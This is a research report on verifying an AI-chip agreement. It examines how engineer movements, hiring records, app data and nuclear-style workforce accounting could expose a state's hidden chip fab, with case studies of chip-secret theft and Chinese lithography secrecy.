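Chinese companies have wanted South Korean engineers mainly for work on memory chips. This matters for AI chips because their high-bandwidth memory is made from DRAM. In the best-known case, a former Samsung manager surnamed Kim moved to CXMT in 2016. Prosecutors accused Kim of passing on Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM process and of recruiting other engineers. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced Kim to seven years in prison. South Korea's National Intelligence Service had referred the case to prosecutors, according to Korean press reports.

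In December 2025, prosecutors investigating CXMT indicted ten more people over a newer generation of Samsung's DRAM. One, a researcher, had allegedly copied hundreds of process steps by hand onto twelve pages. Handwriting leaves no download record or wireless signal, so the methods Nanya used would have missed it. Prosecutors believe the notes helped CXMT develop its own version of the process by 2023.

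Choi Jin-seok, a former executive at Samsung and its rival SK Hynix, allegedly tried to reproduce an entire fab. In June 2023 prosecutors charged him with using stolen Samsung plans, including the cleanroom layout and the order of the process steps, to design a factory in Xi'an. The site was about a mile from Samsung's own fab there. Choi's company had hired about 200 people from Samsung and SK Hynix, but the project ended when its main investor pulled out. Choi denied wrongdoing.

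A second venture, Chengdu Gaozhen, got further. Choi set it up with the Chengdu city government in 2020, and by April 2022 it had made trial wafers of DRAM, according to Seoul police. They arrested Choi in September 2024 on suspicion of using Samsung's 20-nanometre technology. The fab operated openly, with a city government as a partner and dozens of foreign engineers, yet South Korea made its main arrests more than two years after the first wafers were produced.

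### Who noticed, and how long it took

The table shows when the alleged activity began and when the authorities openly acted or the employer reported it to them. Intelligence services may have known earlier.

| Case | Began | Surfaced | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Mong-song at Samsung | 2011, or 2009 if teaching counts | 2011 lawsuit | Employer |
| Kim and CXMT | 2016 | Late 2023 | Intelligence service, by press accounts |
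| Chengdu Gaozhen | 2020 | 2024 | Police |
| SMIC's Samoan front | Not public | March 2025 | Investigation Bureau |
| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | August 2023 | July 2025 | Employer |
| TSMC deputy manager | May 2023 | May 2026 | Employer (copying), spy investigation (link to China) |
| Nanya engineer | March 2026 | By August 2026 | Employer |

Employers were best at detecting the theft of files, because they control the computers and access to the buildings. They were less able to see where the person was going next. Police and intelligence services uncovered the recruitment networks, usually after several years.

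None of the public accounts credits an informant inside a Chinese company. This counts against the theory that someone always talks, but officials rarely reveal informants and could be concealing one when they cite "intelligence". Police may also have relied on witnesses they had already caught. None of these routes is sure to work quickly, which matters for a treaty because a hidden fab could make a great many chips if it ran for three years before discovery.

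### What foreign engineers could tell outsiders

Foreign engineers in a Chinese fab go home on leave, keep in touch with former colleagues and often return for good. A government that wanted to know about SMIC's seven-nanometre process could ask them. Process integration engineers would be the best source on its yield, and managers see expansion plans, such as machine orders and hiring targets for the next building.

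Some of this knowledge goes out of date faster than the rest. A yield figure can be out of date within months, while a building's location remains useful for years. Liang's letter remained useful because it covered milestones and dates.

An expatriate at a declared fab is unlikely to be invited into a secret one, but might notice its effects. Experienced colleagues could leave for an unnamed project. Trainees might arrive, learn to run one type of machine and leave without joining the local staff. Someone might ask for a complete set of process instructions for another site. Each of these has innocent explanations, but an inspector could still ask about it.

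There is little public evidence that governments have collected such information systematically, and laws against poaching may even make it harder to collect. A Taiwanese engineer who joined a disguised Chinese company has broken no secrecy law merely by taking the job, but may avoid the authorities after returning for fear of prosecution. But someone facing ten years in prison has a strong reason to cooperate.

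### The American rule of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The rules also barred "US persons" from supporting the development or production of advanced chips at Chinese fabs without a licence. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live. "Advanced" meant processors of about 16 nanometres or below, DRAM of 18 nanometres or below, and flash memory with at least 128 layers. Support included delivering or servicing equipment and materials, even if they contained nothing American.

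Many of the affected people were born in China or Taiwan, built careers in Silicon Valley and then moved. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 American citizens among the senior executives of sixteen listed Chinese chip companies. That count leaves out ordinary engineers, green card holders and employees of unlisted companies, so the number of US persons in the industry must have been larger.

American equipment makers responded immediately by withdrawing staff stationed at YMTC, China's main producer of flash memory, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. YMTC asked Americans in core technical jobs to leave, according to the Financial Times. Others chose China, including Gerald Yin, the founder of the equipment maker AMEC, who later gave up his American citizenship.

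The departures were a success for export control, at least in the short run, because they took away skills that Chinese companies could not quickly replace. But they also made it harder to find out what those companies were doing, because the people who left, including field service engineers, were the insiders with the closest ties to the United States. In October 2023 Washington exempted US persons who work for companies based in the United States or allied countries, which let some supplier staff return where other controls allowed. The exemption did not cover Americans employed by the Chinese fabs.

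An agreement on AI chips would face the same trade-off. Keeping foreign specialists out of a rival's fabs slows the rival down, but it also leaves the fabs staffed by people who live under that state's control and have few outside contacts. If an agreement allowed some advanced production in declared fabs, the parties might do better to let foreign engineers work there.

### A fab staffed at home

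Nearly all of these cases involve people who moved abroad, or planned to, from places with strict laws protecting chip technology. The victims were private companies with strong reasons to report the losses. A Chinese fab that drew its staff from SMIC would break no foreign law and would not need to offer higher salaries, and SMIC would not report the loss to Taiwanese or American prosecutors.

A hidden line would need few engineers compared with the number China now has. If it had 330 staff and the same mix of jobs as American fabs, it would need roughly 130 engineers. The team that Liang described in 2020 had over 2,000, so the line could take all of its engineers from that team and leave more than nine-tenths of it in place. Hiring foreigners would be an avoidable risk, although China has accepted that risk for the hardest problems, such as the lithography project in Shenzhen that reportedly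 employs former ASML engineers.

The cases are also a biased sample. Changing jobs is usually legal, so the thousands of engineers who moved without stealing anything rarely appear in court records, and thieves who were never detected don't appear at all. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from the prosecutions, because the number of undetected cases is unknown.

A fall in foreign recruitment would be hard to interpret for the same reason. It might mean that Taiwan's and South Korea's laws are working, or that Chinese companies have learned enough to train their own people. The Blue Sea Project and the Nanya case suggest that demand for foreign know-how has not disappeared. That know-how probably remains most useful in memory chips, because South Korean companies still lead in high-bandwidth memory.

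Recruitment abroad would be a better warning sign if the country building a secret fab had never run an advanced one. It would have to hire whole teams from a handful of companies in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, Japan and China. Those companies would notice if dozens of process integration engineers left for the same place, and their governments would have several years to find out why before the new fab produced much.

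## What do job adverts, online profiles and phones give away about a hidden site?

Outsiders have mostly used job adverts, company records and fitness apps to learn more about sites that somebody already knew of. In the best-known cases, these sources did not reveal a completely unknown site. They could still help analysts looking for an undeclared fab decide where to point a satellite or whom to question. But a state that staffed its fab by quietly transferring its own engineers would leave far fewer of these traces.

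### From a job advert to a building

The search for a hidden fab often starts with a job advert. Chinese chipmakers publish detailed ones, some on university careers sites. A campus notice from 芯联集成 (2026), a contract chipmaker also known as United Nova Technology, lists the number of openings for each job, the degree required and the city. If a similar notice in a town with no declared fab asked for experience of etching 14-nanometre chips, an analyst would have two clues, the skill and the place. Either could mislead, since companies advertise in one town for jobs in another, and equipment makers and research labs also hire etching engineers.

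A job advert may leave out the employer's name, but an employee's profile on a networking site can reveal it. For example, an engineer who left SMIC last year might now list an unfamiliar company in the same town. One such profile is weak evidence, because people exaggerate, forget to update their profiles and can be confused with others who have the same name. Ten former colleagues listing the same unfamiliar company would be much stronger evidence.

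An analyst who has a company's name can look it up in China's public company register. The State Council's 2014 disclosure rules require every company to file an annual report and publish its address, telephone number and email, but let it withhold its total number of staff. The *2022年度報告* of 中盈盛達, a finance company in Guangdong, gives full contact details but no headcount. However, a November 2016 notice from three Chinese government agencies made companies publish how many of their employees have social insurance. An analyst could use these figures to see a firm grow from ten insured employees to three hundred.

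That number is wrong if a parent company or a staffing agency insures the workers, and the address may be an office far from the factory. The State Council's *Interim Regulations on Enterprise Information Disclosure (Revised in 2024)* (2024) also provide a legal way to keep a fab out of the register, because a company needs official approval before it publishes anything that involves state secrets or national security. The authorities can punish false filings, but they would have no reason to do so if the state itself were hiding the fab.

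Patents and scientific papers name the members of a team and usually their employer, and grant records can too. In *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, on a hobbyist forum, snake070 and tokenanalyst share technical finds like these, including a Guangdong research grant that ran from 2021 to 2024 and covered measurement methods for 14-nanometre lithography machines. An analyst could look up who led the project and where that person works now. But research on one component doesn't show that anyone has built the machine, let alone a fab that uses it. Papers also come out long after the work, and a secret team may publish nothing.

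Errors add up along such a chain. If each of four steps were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chain would be right only about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Traces that separately point to the same building are much stronger evidence than a long chain in which every step relies on the one before.

### The Yuliangsheng and Aishengna records

On 27 July 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that an unnamed state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, with about five planned for 2026 and roughly twenty for 2027. These machines are the generation before EUV, but chipmakers can use them to make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times.

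*China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, a Reuters report by Potkin published the next day, named the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The name came from one anonymous source, who also said that Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng, a lithography start-up, and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, an older state-backed firm.

Reuters also found from records that Aishengna was established in August 2023, with registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) and two shareholders, both state-owned. It has no website. Corporate and recruitment records list it at the same Shanghai address as Yuliangsheng.

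The shared address makes the source's account of merged teams more believable, but two unrelated tenants of one business park could also share an address. It also doesn't indicate what either company makes. Neither company answered Reuters' questions.

Aishengna had existed for almost three years by then. A billion-dollar company with no website looks suspicious in hindsight, but analysts would have had to pick it out of a huge register. The data provider Wind covers more than 200 million Chinese enterprises, according to Bloomberg (2023). The Next Web's *China's homegrown DUV chip tool now has a name* noted that earlier coverage of China's DUV machines had pointed to Yuliangsheng instead. So the records were useful mainly for checking a tip from a human source.

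They also left open who controlled Yuliangsheng. In September, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Huawei was coordinating and funding China's lithography suppliers. The report described Yuliangsheng as a spin-off from the equipment maker SiCarrier. Huawei has denied any affiliation with SiCarrier.

Outsiders have had similar trouble working out who owns certain fabs. In May 2025 Tsai and Li, in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition*, relayed South Korean reports that Huawei controlled seven companies that don't publicly admit the link and have eleven fabs between them. The Financial Times had identified one plant as Huawei's own, but Tsai and Li's sources thought it probably belonged to SwaySure, one of the seven. The newspaper had used insiders, visits to the area and satellite images to investigate a group of Huawei-linked plants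 in Shenzhen, according to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China*. For an agreement on chips, a mistake about the owner would matter less than one about the location, because inspectors can visit a building without knowing who owns it.

### What companies let slip when they recruit

Recruiters want to impress candidates, so job adverts can reveal what a company is trying to hide. Kharon, a firm that sells research on sanctions risks, examined MaxOne Semiconductor, which makes probe cards for testing chips. In its share prospectus, MaxOne hid the name of a customer that accounted for more than a third of its sales, calling it "Company B". But in old job adverts, MaxOne boasted that Huawei's chip design arm, HiSilicon, used its products. Kharon concluded that Company B was probably HiSilicon. Neither MaxOne nor Huawei responded.

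Companies also learn to write vaguer adverts. In 2017 an advert from the chip designer Triductor described a team that worked on HiSilicon's chips. By 2021 its advert mentioned only "a leading domestic IC design company" (IC means integrated circuit), though it still disclosed that about 300 Triductor staff worked inside that company. Kharon could identify the company as HiSilicon because it had the older advert. Anyone who wants to use adverts to check compliance with an agreement should therefore start archiving them well before the agreement exists.

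A lack of job adverts is harder to interpret than vague adverts. Even TSMC and Samsung barely appeared in CSET's sample of American adverts, so finding none is poor evidence that there is no fab.

### Fitness trackers and study cards

Workers' devices can reveal what their employer never published. Strava, an app for recording runs and bicycle rides, released a world map of its users' activity. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, noticed that American bases stood out on it. The routes soldiers jogged around their compounds showed up as bright outlines in places where hardly anyone else used the app.

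Others soon found more sites, but most were open secrets, according to Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018), a guide by a group that investigates with public information. The map showed activity at a missile command headquarters in Taiwan, for example, but local reporters had already located it after looking into missile carriers disguised as delivery trucks. In Niger, runners' routes traced a compound near the town of Arlit, which was probably connected to an American military office that contract documents had disclosed in 2016, according to The Intercept's *Fitness Tracker Data Highlights Sprawling U.S. Military Footprint in Africa* (2018).

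Strava's tracks gave new information about the people inside, suggesting which paths they used and how often. This would help somebody planning an attack. WGBH (2018) reported that the Pentagon was reviewing its rules on devices that record such tracks.

The map was also very uneven. Thousands of Russian soldiers had passed through a large camp near the Ukrainian border, but Bellingcat found only slight activity there, because Strava had far fewer Russian users. Several experts quoted in WIRED's *Strava Data Heat Maps Expose Military Base Locations Around the World* (2018) said the map worked best for Western sites in developing countries. A fab on the edge of a Chinese city would be nearly the opposite case, because Strava users might be rare there and any tracks could just as well belong to workers at the factory next door.

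Phone location data would be more useful, if a foreign service could get it. The small hidden line estimated earlier would have about fifty technicians changing shift every twelve hours, a pattern that might distinguish it from an office or a warehouse. But many legal factories run the same shifts, and a ban on phones at the site would hide much of the pattern.

In the second case, American troops who guard nuclear weapons in Europe had to memorise long security procedures, and some made flashcards on free websites without realising that anyone could read them. Some of the cards described in Bellingcat's *US Soldiers Expose Nuclear Weapons Secrets Via Flashcard Apps* (2021) identified which shelters had vaults and whether each vault was "hot", meaning that it held live weapons, or "cold", as DW's *US troops accidentally leak nuclear secrets via study apps* explained. Others included camera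 positions, patrol patterns and the secret words that guards use to signal that they are under threat. The soldiers made the cards between 2013 and 2021, and many stayed public until Bellingcat contacted NATO and the American military, according to NTI's *When We Leaked Nuclear Secrets on a Free App*.

Researchers had known about the bases for years, although governments neither confirm nor deny where these weapons are. The Federation of American Scientists, for instance, had published that Volkel air base in the Netherlands had 11 underground vaults with room for up to 44 bombs. Vice reported that Bellingcat found the cards by searching for nuclear jargon together with the names of bases already known to hold the weapons. The method therefore depended on already having a list of places.

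New technicians at a fab have a lot to memorise. If some of them put machine names and alarm codes on a flashcard website, a search for the jargon alone might find the cards, but they would reveal the fab's location only if someone had typed it in. The cards would be more useful for investigating a declared fab suspected of running a forbidden process, since the machine names would be a clue to that process.

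### Fewer records for foreigners

In 2023 China closed off much of the material that foreign analysts had relied on. Reuters' *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (2023) reported that users abroad could no longer open Qichacha and Tianyancha, two services for searching the company register, and that CNKI, the main academic database, had restricted access to theses and conference papers from April. Wind withdrew its company-register data from overseas users. The Wall Street Journal's *China Locks Information on the Country Inside a Black Box* reported that the restrictions also covered patents and procurement documents.

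The Wall Street Journal reported that research by two Washington think tanks, one of them CSET, had contributed to Beijing's decision to restrict overseas access to Chinese data, according to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty*. Some of that research used open sources to study the Chinese military's use of AI. Analysts who publish a discovery may therefore lose the source that led them to it, which is a good reason for governments to keep some of this work private.

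The restrictions were never complete. Researchers got around them with virtual private networks, which make a user abroad appear to be in China, or bought documents from sellers on the shopping site Taobao. Later in 2023, Qichacha announced an overseas version with Beijing's approval, starting with business customers in Singapore and Hong Kong, according to the South China Morning Post. Private firms also sell such research to governments. One, the Dutch company Datenna, opened an American subsidiary that year as government demand grew, according to Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions* (2023). Reuters could still use corporate and recruitment records in July 2026. The obstacles probably matter more to independent researchers than to intelligence agencies, which have other means of access.

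Online profiles have become scarcer as well. LinkedIn announced in October 2021 that it would close its Chinese service. It replaced the service with InCareer, a plain jobs app, which it shut in August 2023, according to TechNode (2023). By then InCareer had under a million monthly users, against 18 million for the Chinese site 51Job, by figures in Fortune (2023). Foreign engineers and Chinese engineers who have worked abroad may still have LinkedIn profiles, but a graduate who has spent a whole career at SMIC, the sort of person a careful state would choose for a hidden fab, is much less likely to have one.

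### False alarms

China has a large legal chip industry that hires the same people a hidden fab would need. 芯联集成, which makes power chips and sensors for products such as cars, wanted 27 equipment engineers in one campus recruitment round. ASML (2026) advertised to Chinese graduates this spring and has more than 2,000 employees in mainland China. A research laboratory can also look like a fab in its job adverts. i-BRAIN's *Senior Process Engineer (KrF Stepper)* is an advert for someone to run a lithography machine and develop processes for it, but the work is research and prototyping.

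Strava data also produced false alarms. The Burning Man festival, for example, showed up as a geometric pattern in the Nevada desert that looked like a secret base. Bellingcat warned that users can fake their locations. A state could do the same, or post fake job adverts, to waste inspectors' time.

None of these investigations has a measured error rate, so they don't show how often hiring records and phone data would reveal a hidden fab. Researchers could measure this by giving analysts only the public traces of some declared fabs, mixed with those of other factories, and counting how many they identify correctly.

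Even a good method would produce mostly false alarms, because hidden fabs would be so rare. Suppose a country had 200 plausible sites, one of which was a hidden fab. A method that detected a real fab nine times in ten, and wrongly flagged one ordinary site in twenty, would flag about ten ordinary sites. Each flagged site would have only about an 8% chance of being the fab, which is far too low for a public accusation. It might be high enough to justify inspections, since visiting all the flagged sites, about eleven, would give a 90% chance of finding the fab.

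## Can counting engineers put a ceiling on a state's hidden chip production?

Inspectors could look for a secret fab by counting a country's chip engineers, subtracting everyone with a known job, and checking whether enough people remain to run one. With realistic errors, a count of the whole chip workforce would probably miss even a full-size commercial fab. A count of a few thousand rare specialists might reveal a fab that size, but probably not a small one.

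### From missing people to hidden wafers

The number of people left over is the residual:

residual = people with the skill − staff of declared fabs − people known to work elsewhere

"Elsewhere" includes equipment makers, universities, chip design firms and jobs outside the industry. If every figure were exact, the residual would be the largest number of people who could be working in a hidden fab. Most of these people would probably be doing something harmless that nobody had recorded, so the residual is a ceiling on the hidden workforce, not an estimate of it. Dividing it by the number of workers a fab needs for each thousand wafers of monthly capacity gives a ceiling on hidden production.

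Every figure has an error, usually measured by the standard error, which is roughly the typical size of the mistake in an estimate. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the standard error is 4,000 for the supply of skilled people and 3,000 for the number working elsewhere, it is 5,000 for the residual (the number of skilled people unaccounted for), even with a perfect count of staff in declared fabs. The residual is usually much smaller than the totals used to calculate it, so a modest error in a total can be larger than the residual itself.

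### How nuclear inspectors decide that something is missing

Inspectors at nuclear plants have the same problem with uranium and plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines "material unaccounted for" in its safeguards glossary as:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

To account for engineers, inspectors would start with last year's number of specialists, add graduates and arrivals from abroad, and subtract those who died, retired or emigrated. They would then compare the result with the number of specialists they could find this year.

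In plants that process loose material, such as powders and liquids, the IAEA expects the measured amount to differ from the recorded amount even when nobody has stolen anything, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to the equipment. The expected uncertainty is 0.2% for a uranium enrichment plant, 1% for a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, and 25% for a separate waste store.

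An inspector therefore has to choose how large a difference should raise an alarm. With an alarm level of 1.645 standard errors, chance alone would trigger the alarm 5% of the time. A real loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors above that level to trigger the alarm 95% of the time, so the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is about 3.29 standard errors.

Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, cites a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of MIT for Japan's Rokkasho plant. With a 1% measurement error and one stocktaking a year, about 246 kilograms of plutonium could disappear before inspectors could be confident of a loss. Their goal was to detect a loss of 8 kilograms, the amount they treat as enough for a bomb.

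### An invented example with engineers

As an invented example, suppose a country has 100,000 people who have worked in a fab, and the residual has a standard error of 5,000. The smallest shortfall inspectors could reliably detect would be about 16,500 people, so a hidden fab with 2,500 staff would be far too small to show up. If the residual were 2,000, inspectors could conclude with 95% confidence only that at most about 10,200 people were missing. TSMC plans for 67 workers per thousand wafers a month in Arizona. At that ratio, 10,200 people could process about 150,000 wafers a month, five times the capacity of TSMC's first fab there.

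Better measurement would not help enough, because even with an error of 1%, the standard for plutonium, the smallest reliably detectable shortfall would be about 3,300 people.

Suppose inspectors count only specialists in process integration and lithography. The country has 3,000 of them, and the standard error is 60. The smallest detectable shortfall drops to about 200, so a hidden fab that needed 200 of these people would be at the limit of detection. The table gives the chance of an alarm for hidden fabs of several sizes, with the alarm threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate.

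| Pool | Standard error | People from the pool in the hidden fab | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 fab workers | 5,000 | 330 | 6% |
| 100,000 fab workers | 5,000 | 2,500 | 13% |
| 100,000 fab workers | 5,000 | 16,450 | 95% |
| 3,000 specialists | 60 | 40 | 16% |
| 3,000 specialists | 60 | 130 | 70% |
| 3,000 specialists | 60 | 200 | 95% |

The small hidden line estimated earlier would have 330 staff, about 130 of them engineers. If every engineer came from the pool of 3,000, inspectors would have a 70% chance of an alarm. But most of them would look after a single type of machine. If only 40 were rare specialists, the chance would fall to 16%.

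Inspectors could accept more false alarms. Lyman argues that the 5% standard for false alarms, which dates from the 1970s, is too cautious when a missed theft could lead to a nuclear attack. Allowing 20% would reduce the smallest detectable group of specialists from about 200 to 150, but that still wouldn't reliably catch a small production line.

A ceiling measured in wafers also has to be extremely low to be useful. If inspectors found a residual of 20 specialists, the 95% upper limit would be about 120. If a fab needed 200 specialists to start 30,000 wafers a month, 120 could start about 18,000. At perfect yield, a fab that size could produce in one day the roughly 530 wafers needed to violate even the most permissive limits on AI training. The calculation is therefore more useful for checking whether enough specialists are missing to run any fab at all.

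### Names are better than totals

Nuclear inspectors can be much more accurate when they count whole objects, such as sealed fuel assemblies with serial numbers. Where a site holds only such items, the IAEA expects no difference between the records and the count, and investigates any discrepancy. A list of named engineers is more like a set of numbered fuel assemblies than a tank of plutonium solution. A total tells inspectors only that about 60 people might be missing, whereas a list lets them ask where each of the 60 is. Sixty people who retired from different companies are much less suspicious than 40 who left the same department in one spring.

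Inspectors can also check a random sample of the specialists on a list. If 40 of 3,000 listed specialists worked in a hidden fab, a sample of 200 would include at least one of them about 94% of the time. Inspectors would still have to detect that person, and a state could try to prevent this by preparing cover stories or bringing people back for the day.

Much of the error in a large count comes from definitions. If each of 100,000 people had an independent 5% chance of being misclassified, most of the mistakes would cancel, leaving a random error of only about 70. An error of 5,000 would have to come from something that affects thousands of people at once, such as a disagreement over whether technicians at solar-panel factories have fab skills. Counting more carefully or repeating the count wouldn't fix that kind of error.

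Year-to-year changes in the number of specialists are easier to measure than the total, because a mistake in defining who counts as a specialist affects both counts and largely cancels. A drop of 200 might therefore stand out even if nobody agreed on the total. This is a reason to begin counting before an agreement takes effect. Otherwise, a state could staff its hidden fab before the first count, and the missing specialists would not show up as a drop.

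A narrow list of engineers works only if every fab needs the skill it covers and inspectors know nearly everyone who has that skill, including those with no online profile.

### Mistakes that break the ceiling

Some mistakes make the ceiling higher than necessary but leave it valid. For example, if an engineer has become a teacher and no one recorded it, the engineer stays in the residual of people who might work in a hidden fab. The ceiling is invalid if it falls below what the hidden fab can make, which happens when inspectors undercount the skilled people, accept false evidence that someone works elsewhere, or overestimate how many workers a fab needs.

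New graduates are the easiest problem to handle. Leaving them out would make the ceiling too low, but inspectors could count every graduate in a relevant subject. The ceiling would then be higher than necessary, since many graduates never work in a fab, but it would still be valid. Inspectors face the same choice with retired engineers. Removing them makes the ceiling too low if some secretly return to work, but keeping them in makes the residual grow every year. If 3% of 3,000 specialists left each year, a decade of departures would add about 900 people to it, far more than the 200 that inspectors could detect.

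Secret training is harder to deal with. A hidden fab's first engineers would probably have to learn in a declared fab or laboratory, where inspectors might record their names. Once the hidden fab was running, it could train recruits who might never appear on any list. Nuclear inspectors face a similar gap, because a secret enrichment plant can run on undeclared uranium.

The most serious problem is probably that a hidden fab could share staff with a declared one. An engineer who spends three days a week at the declared site and two at the hidden one has a real job that colleagues can confirm. Inspectors would subtract that person from the residual, so the residual could be zero even if the hidden fab had all the engineers it needed. Counting everyone at every site on the same day would help with engineers, but less with technicians, because on Kumamoto's shift pattern three out of four would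 have a legitimate reason to be absent.

A state could also overstate its staff numbers. If it declared 3,000 staff at a fab that had 2,700, it could hide the other 300 elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart propose inspections to check whether a fab has the capacity its owner claims, and inspectors could compare that capacity with the declared headcount. But the plants and plans examined earlier range from 31 to 100 workers per thousand wafers, so 300 extra people would hardly stand out. Nuclear inspectors take their own measurements and don't rely on the operator's figures alone. Similarly, even if an agreement obliged states to hand over staff lists, inspectors would need independent evidence that each person listed does the declared job.

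A fab that values secrecy over profit might also run with fewer people. Inspectors who assumed commercial staffing levels would then underestimate how many wafers it could process, and greater automation would cause the same mistake. Lower yield has the opposite effect because fewer of the chips work. Suppose inspectors expect 200 people to process 3,000 wafers a month with 80% of the chips working, the equivalent of 2,400 perfect wafers. If the hidden fab processes 6,000 wafers but only 30% of the chips work, it makes the equivalent of 1,800. It has exceeded the inspectors' ceiling on wafers but is still under their ceiling on working chips, which it would exceed at that volume if yield rose above 40%.

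### What happens when the numbers don't match

A discrepancy can take years to explain. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, the amount of plutonium unaccounted for had reached about 69 kilograms by 1994, according to Lyman. Powder had stuck inside the sealed boxes where staff handled plutonium, but the instruments for measuring it were too imprecise to rule out the loss of enough for a bomb. The operator resisted opening the boxes until a campaign group revealed the dispute. Cleaning and replacing equipment cost $100 million, and the operator took more than two years to report that the figure was below 10 kilograms.

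An unexplained gap of 200 engineers could lead to a similar argument. The accused state might say the engineers had left the industry and refuse to provide their addresses, citing privacy. If the dispute lasted two years, a hidden fab could make chips throughout.

Accounts can still reveal a problem that other safeguards miss. In 2005, staff who kept the nuclear accounts at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant noticed the first sign of a leak that had been going on for about eight months. Several safety instruments were out of order at the time. The leak released liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium inside the plant.

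### Earlier attempts to count a hidden industry

Nobody appears to have published a calculation that uses the number of chip engineers to put a ceiling on a state's hidden production. The closest precedent based on a workforce comes from research on the Soviet defence industry. In 1992, Horrigan subtracted the sum of the employment figures for each branch of the economy from total Soviet employment in 1985, and took the difference to be hidden defence workers. Earle and Komarov, in *Measuring Defense Conversion in Russian Industry*, found it amazing that this might be a reasonable approach, given how little other information existed.

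Estimating the secret workforce by subtracting the branch totals from the national total depended on Soviet statisticians including secret workers in the national total but leaving them out of the branches. A state that expected foreigners to do this subtraction could spread its hidden engineers across ordinary branches, and the difference would disappear. Earle and Komarov report estimates of the Soviet defence workforce ranging from 6 million to 12 million, partly because some estimates count researchers and service staff and others don't. Many Soviet factories also made both weapons and consumer goods, so even a perfect list of employees would not have settled who was a defence worker.

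The CIA tried the same kind of subtraction with money. Freeman's *A New Source for Figures on Soviet Military Output*, a secret article from the early 1960s that the agency later released, starts with a Soviet textbook's figure of 255 billion roubles for machine building and metalworking in 1958. Freeman removed metalworking, repairs, double counting and consumer goods, and adjusted for trade, which left about 144 billion roubles' worth of capital equipment. Subtracting 82 billion for civilian investment left 62 billion, Freeman's estimate for weapons and other secret equipment. A separate calculation from national income gave 58 billion.

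The agreement between the two results is impressive, though Freeman considered the findings too uncertain for official estimates. The textbook figure fit the other data only after the analysts assumed that Soviet statisticians had changed which repair work they counted. The method could tolerate such problems because the hidden part was about 43% of the capital equipment. A 5% error in the total would have changed the answer by only about 7 billion roubles. A hidden fab with 2,500 of a country's 100,000 fab workers would be 2.5% of the total, so the same 5% error would be twice the size of the fab's workforce.

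Spies can sometimes supply a headcount directly. The CIA's *Number of Wismut A.G. Employees in 1950 and Total Production Value* (1951) passed on unevaluated information that Wismut, a Soviet-controlled uranium company in East Germany, had 242,000 non-Russian employees. But Wismut was far too large to hide, and a headcount alone doesn't show how much uranium the workers produced.

In work on AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten do the subtraction for chips instead of people. Of the 4.5 million frontier AI chips Epoch AI had not traced to a specific company, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain untraced, and they use that number as a rough limit on the largest hidden cluster. They give no margin of error, and they already consider a facility a tenth that size difficult to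 conceal.

Scher and colleagues come closest to a count of people. They count 896,000 employees at ten large hardware companies and suggest that the crucial researchers may number only a few thousand. The total includes everyone at Samsung and Huawei, which also make phones, so it is far too broad for calculating how many skilled people are unaccounted for. Their draft treaty would monitor where certain AI researchers work, and they suggest that states could extend this to chip engineers or, more cheaply, monitor the companies. Monitoring companies would show who works in declared fabs, but inspectors still could not calculate how many skilled people were unaccounted for, because they would not know how many others had the skills.

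## How does China keep engineers in sensitive chip programmes from talking or leaving?

China enforces secrecy inside its chip projects, limits foreign travel and heavily penalises disclosure. The best-documented case is a laboratory in Shenzhen that built a prototype EUV lithography machine. The project stayed out of the press for most of a year after the machine was finished, until several insiders described it to a news agency.

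### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in a high-security laboratory had finished building one early that year. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor, whereas ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus. It could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

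The team included former ASML engineers, some of them Chinese-born and recently retired. Retired engineers still have the knowledge but face fewer professional constraints. One veteran received an identity card in a false name with his signing bonus. He recognised former colleagues who also had aliases, and was told to use their false names at work. A second source confirmed that recruits received such cards, to hide their identities from other workers in the building. Tom's Hardware (2025) says instead that China wanted to stop foreign spies noticing so many specialists in one place. Reuters doesn't mention this, but aliases would make it harder to track rare specialists by name.

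The size of that engineer's bonus isn't public. Signing bonuses started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) in a wider drive to recruit chip experts from abroad, which China launched in 2019. Two sources said that some recruits with foreign citizenship also received Chinese passports and kept their foreign ones, although China officially prohibits dual citizenship. A Chinese passport makes it easier to settle in China, but it could also give the authorities a reason to treat the holder as a citizen and stop them from leaving.

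About 100 recent graduates work on copying parts from lithography machines. A camera films each desk, reportedly to document how they take parts apart and put them back together, and those who succeed earn a bonus. The cameras would also make it risky to photograph a document.

The strictest living conditions Reuters describes apply to Huawei's chip teams across the country, not specifically to the Shenzhen laboratory. Team members often sleep on site and are not allowed to go home during the working week. Huawei restricts phone access for the more sensitive teams and keeps the teams apart so that they don't know what the others are doing.

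### What the insiders knew

Reuters relied mainly on two people with knowledge of the project. They and a third source described a network of companies and state institutes, coordinated by Huawei, with thousands of engineers. Four people familiar with Huawei described its wider role in the chip industry. These groups may overlap, so the report doesn't show how many people leaked. Reuters also doesn't say whether any of them worked in the laboratory.

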